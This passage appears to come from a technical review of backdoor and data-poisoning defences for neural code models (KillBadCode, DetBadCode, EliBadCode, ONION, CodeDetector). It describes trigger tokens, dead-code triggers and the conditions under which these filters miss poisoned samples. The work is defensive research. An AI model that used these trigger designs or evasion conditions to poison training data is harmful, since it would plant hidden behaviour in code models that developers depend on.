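These numbers need care, because some of them match the results for other methods in the same paper. The FPR range for CodeDetector on code search is 1.11% to 20.31%, exactly the range for DetBadCode. Its recall range on code repair is the same as that of spectral signatures. Matches this exact suggest a copying error. (The FPRs are also hard to reconcile with the precision that Li and colleagues published.)

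CodeDetector also has 0% recall on BadCode (Fixed), whose trigger is the single token `rb`, although Yuan and colleagues write that it can catch such triggers. On Devign, accuracy can drop only slightly, which could explain the failure. That can't explain the same result in clone detection, where a working trigger can reduce F1 to zero.

The two teams also disagree about whether CodeDetector's code was available. In 2022, Li and colleagues described it as open source and linked to a GitHub repository. Sun and colleagues write that it is not open source, and that they emailed Li's team for help but got no reply. Ghannoum and Ghafari (2025), in *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models*, compare their detector only with ONION, a filter adapted from work on ordinary text. They call ONION "the only publicly available state-of-the-art model for poison detection". Their choice fits Sun and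 colleagues' account, but doesn't show what the repository contained in 2022.

The test with separate tokens is the most useful evidence from the dispute because it gives a clear reason why CodeDetector should miss triggers made of common tokens. The near-zero recall figures are too unreliable to show how CodeDetector performs on simpler triggers, and the original 100% figure still lacks independent confirmation.

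### Searching a finished model for its trigger

All of these methods need the training data. A defender without it can still search the finished model for a trigger. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced EliBadCode, which does this using full access to the model and a small set of clean samples.

For each possible label $y$, EliBadCode looks for a sequence of tokens $t$ that makes the model give that label to clean samples:

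$$\min_t \; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(s \oplus t),\, y)\big]$$

Here $s$ is a clean sample, $s \oplus t$ is that sample with the tokens $t$ inserted, and $f$ is the model. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is small when the model gives the label $y$. If inserting tokens makes the model give one label much more easily than the others, that label is probably the attacker's target.

CodeBERT has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, so there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible five-token triggers. To reduce this number, EliBadCode excludes every token that can't form part of a legal name in the programming language. A Java name starts with a letter, `$` or `_`, and the characters after that can also be digits, so tokens that contain brackets, operators or quotation marks are excluded. This leaves 15,838 tokens for Java and makes the number of five-token sequences about 320 times smaller.

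The restriction uses the same grammar rules as a parser check. Sun and colleagues expect attackers to hide triggers in function and variable names, and an illegal name would cause a syntax error that could get the sample thrown out before training. They exclude only what the language forbids and ignore conventions such as `camelCase`, because an attacker can break those and still produce valid code.

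Even the smaller vocabulary is too large to search exhaustively, so EliBadCode starts with five random tokens and improves them step by step. It uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements, tries 64 versions that each change one token, and keeps the best. In each sample, it replaces the name the model is least sensitive to with these tokens, because a real trigger works anywhere, while almost any odd name can change the prediction in a sensitive position. EliBadCode then drops tokens that contribute little and fine-tunes the model on correctly labelled samples containing the recovered trigger, so that the model stops responding to it.

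On a CodeBERT defect detector with the trigger `testo_init`, this repair lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.24%, while accuracy fell from 63.07% to 62.57%. When Sun and colleagues removed the vocabulary restriction, the search found no useful trigger and the ASR stayed at 100%. Adaptive triggers were harder to remove. After the repair, their ASR was still about 10% in defect detection and 14% to 16% in clone detection.

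The restriction also rules out dead code such as `if (rand() < 0)`, which needs brackets and operators. Sun and colleagues accept this because they think people and static analysis tools can easily detect whole-statement triggers. But dead code passes a grammar check, so a defender would need something stronger to detect it.

EliBadCode repairs one model but doesn't clean the dataset, so another model trained on the same data can get the same backdoor. A defender who has the data could search it for the trigger EliBadCode recovers, but that trigger is only approximate. It was six edits away from the real one in defect detection and five in clone detection, so a search for the exact text would probably miss the poisoned samples. Searching for its individual tokens might work better if one of them is a rare piece of the real trigger, such as `testo`.

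## How can a small language model of clean code find triggers?

With KillBadCode, the defender trains a very simple language model on about 2,000 clean functions, then uses it to find tokens in the suspect dataset that don't fit their surroundings. Training takes seconds and doesn't require labels. CodeDetector and the clustering methods instead start with a model that has already learned the backdoor.

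### Measuring how predictable code is

After typing `for (i = 0; i < 10;`, most programmers will type `i++) {`. Hindle, Barr and colleagues (2016) argued in *On the Naturalness of Software* that much of the code people write is this repetitive, and that simple statistics can capture the repetition. Researchers call this property naturalness.

Hindle and colleagues measured it with n-gram models, which predict each token from the $n-1$ tokens before it. A 4-gram model uses three tokens of context. It learns by counting sequences in the training code. If `i < 10` occurs 50 times and `;` follows it 45 times, the model gives `;` a probability of 0.9 in that context. A sequence that never occurred in training would get a probability of zero, so most n-gram models use smoothing, which reserves a little probability for unseen sequences.

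Cross-entropy turns these probabilities into a score for a whole sample. For a 4-gram model and a sample $s$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$, the score is

$$H(s) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log_2 P(t_i \mid t_{i-3}, t_{i-2}, t_{i-1})$$

A token with probability 1/2 contributes 1 bit to the sum, and one with probability 1/1,024 contributes 10. Natural code has a low average. Some studies instead report perplexity, which is $2^{H}$ and ranks samples in the same order.

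In the Java projects that Hindle and colleagues tested, cross-entropy fell quickly as $n$ rose to 3 or 4, then levelled off. It ended below 2 bits in some projects, compared with nearly 8 for English text. They also found that a model trained on one project predicted other projects less well than unseen parts of the same project, because each project has its own names and coding conventions.

A trigger can raise the cross-entropy in several places at once. Suppose an attacker changes `buffer` to `buffer_rb` in the line `return buffer->offset;`. A 4-gram model might give these scores (the numbers are invented):

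| Token | Bits with `_rb` | Bits after deleting `_rb` |
|---|---|---|
| `return` | 1 | 1 |
| `buffer` | 2 | 2 |
| `_rb` | 14 | |
| `->` | 6 | 1 |
| `offset` | 7 | 3 |
| `;` | 4 | 1 |
| **Average** | **34/6 ≈ 5.7** | **8/5 = 1.6** |

The model gives `_rb` a very low probability. It also predicts the next three tokens badly, because `_rb` is part of their context. Deleting `_rb` eliminates all four bad predictions and lowers the average by about 4 bits. In a function with 200 tokens, the same deletion would lower the average by only about 0.1 bits.

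Yuan and colleagues write the cross-entropy formula without dividing by $N$, though their diagram of the method includes the division. The method needs this division because, without it, deleting almost any token would lower the score just by making the sample shorter.

### Why ONION fails on code

The idea of deleting tokens to find triggers comes from a defence for ordinary text. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, screened the sentences that users send to a finished model. ONION computes the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole sentence, deletes word $i$ and computes the new perplexity $p_i$. The word's suspicion score is

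$$f_i = p_0 - p_i$$

If the score is above a threshold, ONION removes the word before the sentence reaches the model. For example, in "I really love cf this 3D movie", deleting `cf` makes the sentence much more predictable. Across the attacks that Qi and colleagues tested, ONION lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by an average of 56 percentage points, while accuracy on normal sentences fell by about 1 point.

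Some normal words score as high as triggers. In one clean film review, the word "soccer" scored 86.90, while the trigger `mb` scored 86.88 in another review. Removing a normal word does little harm in ONION, because a review usually keeps its meaning without one unusual word, but a dataset filter can delete a whole sample over one wrongly flagged token. ONION removed at least one normal word from 29% of the clean reviews, so a filter that deleted every review with a flagged word would have discarded 29% of them. A function can have hundreds of tokens, which gives the filter many more chances to flag one wrongly than in these one-sentence reviews.

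ONION can also miss a trigger in code completely. Sun and colleagues tried it on the C function `buffer_end` after inserting a trigger, an `if` statement with an impossible condition. The ordinary tokens `static` and `uint8_t` had positive scores, but every token in the trigger had a negative one. This is probably because the inserted statement is well-formed, so deleting one bracket or operator breaks it and makes the code less natural.

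Sun and colleagues then turned ONION into a dataset filter and ran it on all four datasets with five attacks each. Its average false positive rate (FPR) ranged from 63% on clone detection to 80% on code search, while its average recall was between 25% and 43%. A recall so far below the FPR is odd, because poisoned samples are mostly ordinary code and should be flagged at least as often as clean ones. Sun and colleagues may have counted a poisoned sample as found only if ONION flagged the trigger itself.

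Scoring whole samples by perplexity doesn't solve the problem either. When Sun and colleagues inserted `rb` or a line of dead code into clean Devign functions, perplexity rose overall, more so with dead code. But the scores of clean and poisoned functions overlapped too much for any threshold to separate them well.

### Adding up the falls across the dataset

Like ONION, KillBadCode deletes one token at a time, but it identifies suspicious tokens only after processing the whole dataset.

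1. Split the clean functions into tokens and train a 4-gram model on them.
2. Take a sample from the suspect dataset and compute its cross-entropy, $e$.
3. Delete one token, compute the new cross-entropy, $e_i$, and put the token back. Do this for every token in the sample.
4. Whenever $e_i$ is lower than $e$, add the fall, $e - e_i$, to that token's running total. Ignore any rise.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every sample in the dataset.
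6. Sort the tokens by their totals and treat the top ten as triggers.
7. Delete every sample that contains at least one of these ten tokens.

Sun and colleagues illustrate the benefit of adding up the falls with two tokens, the trigger `rb` and the ordinary token `hex`. In a single function, deleting `hex` lowered the perplexity more than deleting `rb` did. Over the whole dataset, `rb` had a much larger total. Here is a small version with invented numbers:

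| Sample | Fall from deleting `hex` | Fall from deleting `rb` |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| B | None (it rises) | 0.35 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| D | Token absent | 0.40 |
| E | Token absent | 0.30 |
| **Total** | **0.65** | **1.90** |

In sample A, `hex` looks more suspicious than the trigger, `rb`. But programmers use `hex` where it makes sense, so it usually fits the code around it. The attacker adds `rb` to unrelated names in many functions where it doesn't fit.

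A token's total depends on how often it occurs as well as how unnatural it is. Because step 4 ignores rises, a common token can accumulate a high total from many small falls, even if deleting it usually makes the code less natural. This is one way innocent tokens can reach the top ten.

Often, most of the top ten tokens are not triggers. BadCode (Fixed) uses one trigger token, so if `rb` is on the list, the other nine are ordinary code. KillBadCode would also choose ten tokens from a dataset with no poison in it, whereas CodeDetector can classify a dataset as clean. Sun and colleagues tried lists of 5 to 25 tokens and found that recall stopped improving at ten, while the FPR kept rising. DetBadCode later added checks that remove some of the tokens that are not triggers.

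It's less obvious how KillBadCode finds dead code, since deleting one token from a dead statement can make the function less natural. When the poisoned Devign samples contained a fixed piece of dead code such as `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");`, KillBadCode flagged only 3% of clean functions. If its top ten tokens had included `if` or a bracket, it would have flagged nearly all of them, so it must have chosen rarer tokens, such as `rand` or `fail`.

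KillBadCode deletes the whole sample because deleting only the trigger would leave the false label in place. For example, a vulnerable function without `rb` would still have the label "non-defective", and a model would train on that wrong label.

The search doesn't use the labels, so KillBadCode isn't designed to detect an ordinary variable name that happens to occur mostly under one label. Chen and colleagues found that defences applied before training don't consistently remove the backdoors that such names can create in clean data.

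### Results on four datasets

Sun and colleagues poisoned 1% of each training set with each of their five attacks. They report 100% recall in all 20 tests. The table gives the FPR in each test and the time KillBadCode took.

| Attack | Defect detection | Clone detection | Code search | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCode (Fixed) | 3.8% | 2.5% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| BadCode (Mixed) | 5.2% | 12.0% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
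| BNC (Fixed) | 3.0% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 1.5% |
| BNC (Grammar) | 14.9% | 12.4% | 4.7% | 2.7% |
| CodePoisoner (Variable) | 23.4% | 15.6% | 20.3% | 3.8% |
| **Mean FPR** | **10.1%** | **9.1%** | **6.1%** | **2.0%** |
| **Time** | **20 min** | **21 min** | **43 min** | **5 min** |

KillBadCode is much faster than activation clustering and spectral signatures, which each took nearly 25 hours on code repair.

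The FPR varies much more than the recall. CodePoisoner (Variable) has the highest FPR on every dataset, perhaps because its triggers are longer names that contain common pieces. If `init` from `testo_init` reaches the top ten, KillBadCode deletes every clean function that contains `init`.

Several of the published summary figures don't match this table:

- The abstract gives an average FPR of 8.30%, but the mean of the 20 results is 6.8%.
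- The text says that the highest FPR is 10.07%. That is the highest average for one dataset, and the highest single result is 23.43%.
- Yuan and colleagues reprint these results in a column headed "DetBadCode", although they come from KillBadCode, without the later program checks. In another table, they list the same figures under KillBadCode and give lower ones for DetBadCode.
- The average printed for code repair in that reprint is 1.59%, but its five rows average 1.99%.

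The code repair results also cast doubt on whether recall was exactly 100% in every test. Models trained on clean data never output the attacker's program. After KillBadCode filtered the poisoned data, the retrained model still output it for 15.18% of triggered inputs with BadCode (Mixed) and 3.19% with BNC (Grammar). A model would be very unlikely to learn this output if the filter had removed every example of it, so some poisoned samples probably survived. The dataset contained about 467 poisoned samples, so missing even one would have lowered recall to 99.8%.

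In the two classification tasks, the attack success rate (ASR) fell close to that of models trained on clean data. It dropped from 99.24% to 33.53% on defect detection, compared with 30.82% for clean training, and from 100% to 4.00% on clone detection, compared with 1.61%.

Sun and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate of BadCode (Fixed) from 1% to 50% in code repair. Recall stayed at 100%, and the false positive rate rose from 1.25% to 6.25%. They didn't test rates below 1%, where the search should become harder because the trigger's total shrinks while the totals of ordinary tokens stay about the same. At some point the trigger will drop out of the top ten. Wang and colleagues found that ten poisoned samples in 10,000, a rate of 0.1%, could be enough for a successful attack.

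### Why larger models do worse

CodeBERT and Code Llama, a much larger code model from Meta, predict code far better than a 4-gram model. But they performed badly when Sun and colleagues used them in KillBadCode to search the Devign data for `rb`.

| Language model | FPR | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-gram | 3.81% | 100% | 20 minutes |
| CodeBERT | 65.24% | 59.87% | 6 hours 33 minutes |
| Code Llama | 92.87% | 100% | 21 hours 18 minutes |

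With Code Llama, KillBadCode found every poisoned sample but also flagged 93% of the clean ones. With CodeBERT, it flagged clean samples slightly more often than poisoned ones.

Sun and colleagues attribute this to how much context each model uses. The 4-gram model predicts each token from only the three before it, so one unfamiliar token disrupts much of the context for the next prediction. CodeBERT and Code Llama can use the rest of the function, so an inserted token has little effect on how well they predict the others.

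The average perplexity scores for individual tokens support this explanation. Under the 4-gram model, `rb` scored 0.0490, more than 12 times as high as the next-highest token, `L` (0.0039). Under CodeBERT, `rb` scored only 0.0009, the same as the ordinary fragment `oid` and well below the common word `Context` (0.0038).

The larger models' training data probably also contained `rb`. C and Python programmers write `"rb"` to open a file for reading binary data, so it should occur many times in a large collection of public code. The 2,000 functions used to train a small model may not contain it at all, which is useful for this search.

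This result complicates the comparison with ONION. Sun and colleagues ran ONION with Code Llama and KillBadCode with a 4-gram model, so the methods differed in their language model as well as in whether they added up the falls. When both used Code Llama, ONION had an FPR of 68% for BadCode (Fixed) on Devign, and KillBadCode had an FPR of 93%. Adding up the falls raised recall from 35% to 100%, but KillBadCode's low FPR seems to come from the 4-gram model.

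### Why the tokenizer matters

The tokenizer, which divides code into tokens, determines whether all the poisoned samples add to the same total. Suppose an attacker adds `rb` to `get_credential` in one function and to `read_buffer` in another. If the tokenizer separates `rb` from both names, both falls count toward one token. If it joins `rb` to different neighbouring letters in each name, the falls count toward two different tokens, and both may miss the top ten.

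KillBadCode normally uses Code Llama's tokenizer but not the Code Llama model. When Sun and colleagues switched to CodeBERT's tokenizer on Devign, mean recall over the five attacks fell from 100% to 8.37%, and mean FPR rose from 10.07% to 14.53%. They attribute this to CodeBERT's tokenizer dividing code into larger pieces, which can hide a short trigger inside a longer token.

That explanation works for `rb` but less well for dead code. Words such as `rand` and `fail` should remain separate tokens under either tokenizer, yet recall for BNC (Fixed) fell to 8.31%. Every poisoned sample in that test contains the same statement, so flagging any one of its tokens would have found every poisoned sample. The search must have missed every token in the statement and flagged a few poisoned samples only because they also contained a harmless token on the list. Sun and colleagues don't explain why.

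A defender who changes the tokenizer should therefore test the whole filter again, for example by adding a known trigger to some clean functions and checking that it reaches the top ten.

### When the clean code isn't clean

KillBadCode doesn't need much clean code. Sun and colleagues tried between 200 and 4,000 clean functions in the code repair task and saw little improvement beyond 2,000. The choice of functions also made little difference. In three random draws, the average false positive rate stayed between 2.2% and 2.5%, and recall was 100% each time.

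The clean code can also come from a different dataset. In clone detection, Sun and colleagues replaced clean functions from BigCloneBench with Java functions from CodeSearchNet. Recall stayed at 100%, while the false positive rate rose from 2.50% to 3.81%. A small rise is consistent with the work of Hindle and colleagues, since a model trained on some projects can assign low probability to names that are normal in another.

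But the clean code must not contain the trigger. Yuan and colleagues poisoned a small part of that code with BadCode (Fixed) and reran the trigger search on code repair.

| Share of the clean code that was poisoned | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.53% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.09% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 0.28% | 0.21% |

If 0.5% of the 2,000 reference functions are poisoned, ten of them contain `rb`. The 4-gram model learns from those ten that `rb` can appear in ordinary code, so deleting it from a poisoned sample no longer causes an unusually large fall in cross-entropy. Recall drops sharply rather than gradually because the attack uses a single token, and once `rb` is no longer in the top ten, KillBadCode misses almost every poisoned sample.

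The defender therefore can't take the reference code from the dataset that needs cleaning. If 1% of that dataset is poisoned, a random selection of 2,000 functions will contain about 20 poisoned ones.

Yuan and colleagues propose three safeguards, which they describe as practical measures, not guarantees. The simplest is to take the reference code from a well-known benchmark such as CodeXGLUE, then inspect some of it by hand or look for functions with unusually high perplexity. This makes contamination less likely, but many benchmarks contain code from public repositories, and even a reputable one may never have been checked for triggers. If ten functions in a set of 2,000 were poisoned, inspecting 100 of the 2,000 would more likely than not miss all ten.

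The defender can also divide the reference code into several parts, train a separate model on each and compare their lists of likely triggers. If one model's list differs from the others, the defender can investigate that part of the code or leave it out. This should work well when all the poison is in one part, for example because it came from a single project, but it may fail when the poison is spread evenly. With five parts of 400 functions, each part would then contain about two poisoned functions, and all five models might miss the trigger in the same way.

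The third proposal is to start with a small set of carefully verified functions, use it to filter other code, and gradually add the samples that the filter repeatedly classifies as clean. This reduces the amount of code that people have to verify. But a poisoned sample that the filter misses will look clean each time. Once the defender adds it to the reference code, its trigger will look more natural to the filter in the next round.

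## How do syntax-tree and compiler checks decide which flagged samples to keep?

KillBadCode deletes every sample that contains one of its ten suspicious tokens, even though most of those tokens are usually ordinary code. DetBadCode runs the same search but treats the ten tokens as candidates and checks them in two more stages. Token-label analysis drops candidates that are spread evenly over the labels. The removability check then tests whether each sample that still contains a candidate would work without it. An attacker adds the trigger to a program that was already complete, so the program should still work when the trigger is deleted, while deleting a token that the programmer needed usually breaks the code.

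### Does the token favour one label?

Every poisoned sample carries the target output, so the trigger should occur mostly under one label. If an attacker adds `rb` to vulnerable functions and changes their labels from 1 to 0 ("non-defective"), `rb` becomes more common under label 0. Yuan and colleagues count how often each token occurs under each label, then calculate two measures. One is the log frequency ratio:

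$$\text{NFR}(t) = \log \frac{P(t \mid 0)}{P(t \mid 1)}$$

$P(t \mid 0)$ is the frequency of token $t$ in samples labelled 0, and $P(t \mid 1)$ is its frequency in samples labelled 1. A token that is equally common under both labels has a ratio of zero. The other measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$D_{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

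Here $P$ and $Q$ are presumably the token frequencies under the two labels. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so it gives one number for the dataset. To compare tokens, a defender has to look at each token's own term in the sum. Here are three tokens with invented frequencies:

| Token | Per 100,000 tokens, label 0 | Per 100,000 tokens, label 1 | Log ratio | Term in the KL sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
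| `rb` | 12 | 1 | 2.48 | 0.00030 |
| `ctx` | 90 | 60 | 0.41 | 0.00036 |
| `size` | 300 | 290 | 0.03 | 0.00010 |

The log ratio is much larger for `rb`, but the KL term is slightly larger for `ctx` because it multiplies the log ratio by the token's frequency. Yuan and colleagues use both measures but don't explain how they combine them. The log ratio has no finite value for a token that never occurs under label 1, which is likely for an invented name such as `testo`. An implementation has to add a small count to every frequency or treat such tokens separately.

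A candidate stays on the list only if its Z-score is at least 3. A Z-score is the number of standard deviations between a value and its expected value. Yuan and colleagues don't give their formula, and the choice of formula makes a large difference.

One possible formula comes from He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, who used label skew to clean poisoned text datasets:

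$$z = \frac{\hat{p}(y \mid t) - p(y)}{\sqrt{p(y)\,(1 - p(y))/n}}$$

In this formula, $p(y)$ is the share of all samples with label $y$, $\hat{p}(y \mid t)$ is the share among samples that contain token $t$, and $n$ is the number of those samples. About 54% of the functions in Devign are "non-defective". Suppose a trigger occurs in 219 functions, or 1% of the training set, and all of them have that label:

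$$z = \frac{1 - 0.54}{\sqrt{0.54 \times 0.46 / 219}} \approx 13.7$$

The trigger easily passes a cut-off of 3, but a harmless token can pass too. A token that occurs in 1,000 functions, 600 of them "non-defective", scores 3.8, because even a mild skew is statistically significant when $n$ is large. A perfect skew may not be significant if $n$ is small. A trigger in ten functions, all "non-defective", scores only 2.9, so the filter would drop it from the list and keep the poisoned samples.

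Chen and colleagues, who found trigger-like behaviour in normally trained code models, use a different formula with the same cut-off of 3. They take the share of a token's occurrences that fall under the target label, subtract the average share for all tokens, and divide by the standard deviation across the vocabulary, $\sigma$. On Devign, a token found only in "non-defective" functions would score about $0.46/\sigma$, which reaches 3 only if $\sigma$ is below about 0.15. Many rare tokens occur in a single function, so their share is either 0 or 1, which could easily push $\sigma$ higher, and a perfect trigger might then fail the test.

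Yuan and colleagues tried cut-offs from 1 to 5 and recommend 3. The false positive rate (FPR) fell as the cut-off rose, but above 3 the filter began to drop real triggers and recall fell sharply. This test requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't repeat it. The result also doesn't fit the first formula well. On Devign, that formula would give a trigger in 219 functions a score near 14, so a cut-off of 5 would still keep it unless many clean functions also contained the token.

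### Label skew in clean data

Some tokens are skewed towards one label for legitimate reasons. In the clean code search data that Chen and colleagues examined, `filename` had a Z-score of 6.50 for queries that contain "file", and `data` had a Z-score of 17.77 for queries that contain "data". Programmers naturally use `filename` in functions that handle files. Token-label analysis would keep both tokens as candidate triggers, so it protects clean samples only from candidates with little or no skew.

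A filter tested by He and colleagues relied on label skew alone. It scored every word in four text datasets, picked out the extreme outliers (about 18 standard deviations from the mean) and deleted the samples that contained them. With 20% of the samples poisoned, it missed at most 1.2% of the poisoned samples in 11 of 12 tests. The share of clean samples it deleted ranged from 0% to 26.5%. When the trigger was a handful of rare words, it deleted at most 3.6% of the clean samples. When the trigger was a whole sentence, it deleted up to 24.6% on one dataset, probably because the sentence contained common words that became skewed too. Dead code poses the same problem, since it contains common tokens such as `if`. DetBadCode reduces this risk by testing only the ten candidates from the naturalness search.

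He and colleagues also applied the test to syntax trees. They parsed each sentence, recorded the path from the root of the tree to each word's part of speech, and looked for paths that favoured one label. They designed this for attacks whose trigger is a sentence structure rather than fixed words, and on those attacks it missed 0.5% to 10.6% of the poisoned samples. But clean and poisoned sentences share many paths, and across all the attacks the method also removed 3% to 38% of the clean samples. A similar test on code might find dead code that uses different tokens each time but keeps the same tree shape. DetBadCode uses the tree only to see where a candidate token sits.

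### Can the token be deleted?

The removability check applies three rules to each candidate token in a sample.

1. **Meaning.** Deleting the token must not change what the code is meant to do. For a token inside a name, Yuan and colleagues turn the name before and after the deletion into vectors with CodeBERT and compare them by cosine similarity. A high similarity counts as the same meaning.
2. **Syntax.** The code must still parse after the deletion.
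3. **Structure.** The deletion must not cause wider damage. If the token belongs to a larger unit, such as a complete statement, the rest of the code must still compile when the whole unit is gone.

A token is removable only if it passes all three. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two vectors $u$ and $v$ and ignores their length:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

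It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To apply the rules, DetBadCode searches the sample's abstract syntax tree for the node that contains the token. It looks for tokens that form an unnecessary part of an identifier, such as a suffix. It also considers how often the code uses the name and what refers to it. A compiler or interpreter then tests the edited code for the second and third rules.

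Let $T$ be the candidates that survived token-label analysis, and let $R(t, x)$ mean that token $t$ is removable from sample $x$. The decision rule is

$$\text{keep } x \iff \text{there is no } t \in T \text{ in } x \text{ for which } R(t, x) \text{ holds}$$

DetBadCode deletes a sample if any of its candidate tokens is removable, even if the others are essential. Yuan and colleagues chose this rule to avoid missing poisoned samples, and they accept that it also deletes some clean ones.

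The pseudocode differs from the written description. It makes one list of removable tokens for the whole dataset, then deletes every sample that contains a token on the list. If `rb` is removable in one poisoned function, the pseudocode also deletes every clean function that contains `rb` anywhere. The written description twice describes the check as working sample by sample, and the examples below follow that version.

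Neither version uses the sample's own label when deciding whether to delete it. In a label-flipping attack, every poisoned sample carries the target label. Once token-label analysis links `rb` to "non-defective", a function that contains `rb` but is labelled "defective" is very unlikely to be poisoned. Keeping such functions would probably save many clean samples in a two-label task like defect detection.

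### The token rb in four places

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the check with the poisoned function name `get_credential_rb`. The search flagged `rb`, and token-label analysis kept it because it occurs mostly under the target label. In the syntax tree, `rb` is at the end of an identifier. Deleting it and the underscore before it leaves `get_credential`, which is a legal name, so the code still parses. The code also still compiles if every call to the function uses the shorter name. The vectors for the two names are very similar, which suggests that `rb` added no meaning. Because `rb` passes all three rules, DetBadCode deletes the sample.

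The same token can be essential in clean code. The following Python function is an illustration, not an example from the paper:

```
def load(path):
    f = open(path, "rb")
    return f.read()
```

Without the file mode `rb`, the call becomes `open(path, "")`. This parses, but Python raises an error when the line runs, because an empty string isn't a valid mode. Deleting the whole line also breaks the code, because the next line uses `f`. The token therefore isn't removable, and if the function contains no other candidate, DetBadCode keeps the function.

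Both a parser and Python's `compile()` would accept these edits. To protect this sample, the check must detect that `rb` isn't part of an identifier and that later code depends on the line.

Two more clean cases, also illustrations, have different results:

| Code | After deleting `rb` | Removable? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_credential_rb` (poisoned) | `get_credential` | Yes | Delete |
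| `open(path, "rb")` (clean) | `open(path, "")` | No, the call fails when it runs | Keep |
| `rb = 0` (clean) | `= 0` | No, syntax error | Keep |
| `insert_rb` in code for a red-black tree (clean) | `insert` | Probably | Delete |

In the last row, `rb` stands for "red-black", a kind of search tree. A programmer chose the suffix on purpose, but the name without it is still legal and has a similar meaning. The removability check therefore cannot distinguish this name from the poisoned one, and it deletes a clean sample.

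The syntax rule has almost no effect when only part of a name is removed. Chen and colleagues point out that removing one piece of a name such as `align_FN_loads_sam_filename` leaves a shorter name that is still valid. The decision then depends mainly on the similarity score.

That score may not reliably separate tokens that can be deleted without changing the meaning from those that can't. Chen and colleagues took 1,000 functions from the defect detection data and measured how far a trigger moved CodeBERT's internal vectors. Even in a model with an implanted backdoor, the average cosine similarity between the versions with and without the trigger never fell below 0.97. In a clean model with a natural trigger, it was 1.00 in every layer. These were whole functions, where one changed name has little effect, so scores for single names may vary more. But if CodeBERT's similarities also cluster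 near 1 for names, the check would rate too many tokens as removable and keep few of the clean samples that were flagged.

### Clean statements that nobody would miss

For dead code, the check has to consider whole statements. If the trigger is `if (rand() < 0) print("fail");` and `rand` is a candidate, deleting only `rand` leaves the syntax error `if (() < 0)`. The token therefore seems essential, but deleting the whole statement leaves a valid function that does the same as before. Without the third rule's allowance for larger units, DetBadCode would keep samples like this one.

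The same allowance makes many clean statements removable. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* shows one poisoned function that deletes expired files. It contains these two lines, both from the original programmer:

```
log.debug('%s expired, deleted', fn)
os.remove(fn)
```

The first line writes a message to a log. Without it, the function still deletes the file and returns the same result. *Backdooring Neural Code Search* also shows a dead-code trigger made from a logging call, which sits inside a loop that never runs:

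```
for i in range(-20):
    logging.critical("Testmessage:zeahc")
```

A removability check cannot distinguish a programmer's logging call from an attacker's, because both can be deleted safely. If the surviving candidate triggers include a word that appears in ordinary log messages, such as `fail`, the filter will also remove clean functions with those messages. Debug prints, redundant assertions and unused variables cause the same problem.

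The second line, `os.remove(fn)`, has the opposite problem. Without it, the code still parses and compiles, but the function no longer does its job. Only the rule about meaning can protect this line, and comparing the vectors of two names doesn't help when the candidate belongs to a whole statement. DetBadCode would need another way to detect that the function needs the statement.

Research on automatic program repair shows that code with parts deleted can easily pass a compiler. In *Metrics Failure in LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Repair*, Nepal, Aryal and colleagues (2026) asked language models to fix vulnerable C and C++ functions, then gave them the compiler's error messages and let them try again. More of the patches compiled, but on average they became less similar to the human fix. Some of the newly compiling patches had simply deleted code or replaced it with placeholders.

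If deleting a flagged token breaks the code, the code probably depended on it, which is unusual for an inserted trigger. A deletion that leaves the code working is weaker evidence, because the token may be a trigger or one of the many harmless things that programmers write.

### Functions that never compiled

The structure rule requires the edited code to compile, but functions cut out of larger projects often can't. *The FormAI Dataset* (2023) lists Devign among five collections of real C functions that can't be compiled. In *SymLift* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues measured the effect on a set of test programs. All of the complete programs compiled, but only 12% did after the researchers cut them down to single functions.

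Applied literally, the rule would make DetBadCode miss most poisoned samples in such data. If a poisoned function doesn't compile before the trigger is deleted, it won't compile afterwards either, so the rule treats the trigger as not removable and keeps the sample. With a compile rate of 12%, recall could hardly exceed 12%.

Yuan and colleagues report 100% recall on Devign, so their implementation must use a more lenient test. It may only parse the code, or it may ignore errors that were already there.

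A defender who rebuilds the check has to choose explicitly between requiring a successful compile and comparing the errors before and after the token is deleted. Comparing errors is safer. If the original function produces four errors about missing types, and the edited function produces the same four, the deletion did no visible damage. A fifth error suggests that the token was needed. This comparison also helps with damaged samples. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (2023) reports that a few functions in Devign are cut off early. If such a sample doesn't parse before the deletion, a rule that requires valid syntax afterward will always keep it, whether or not it is poisoned.

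But the comparison can miss damage that existing errors hide. When a compiler can't resolve a type, it may be unable to check the code that uses it. An error-tolerant parser can also recover the syntax tree of an incomplete function without working out where each variable gets its value. A check needs that information to tell whether later code depends on a statement.

Another solution is to supply the missing declarations. *JCoffee* (2020) does this for Java. It compiles a partial program, adds the classes and methods that the error messages suggest are missing, and repeats, changing the original code as little as possible. Nepal and colleagues built a similar tool for C and C++. It declares an unknown function as `int f(...);`, which accepts any arguments, an unknown type as a pointer to a generic structure, and an unknown variable as an `int`.

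These tools could also undermine a removability check. Suppose a function declares `count_rb` and uses it twice, and the check deletes the declaration. The compiler should report that `count_rb` is undeclared, but a tool that adds missing declarations would restore it and hide the error, so the deletion would seem harmless. The defender should therefore create the declarations once, from the original sample, and reuse them unchanged when testing the edited version.

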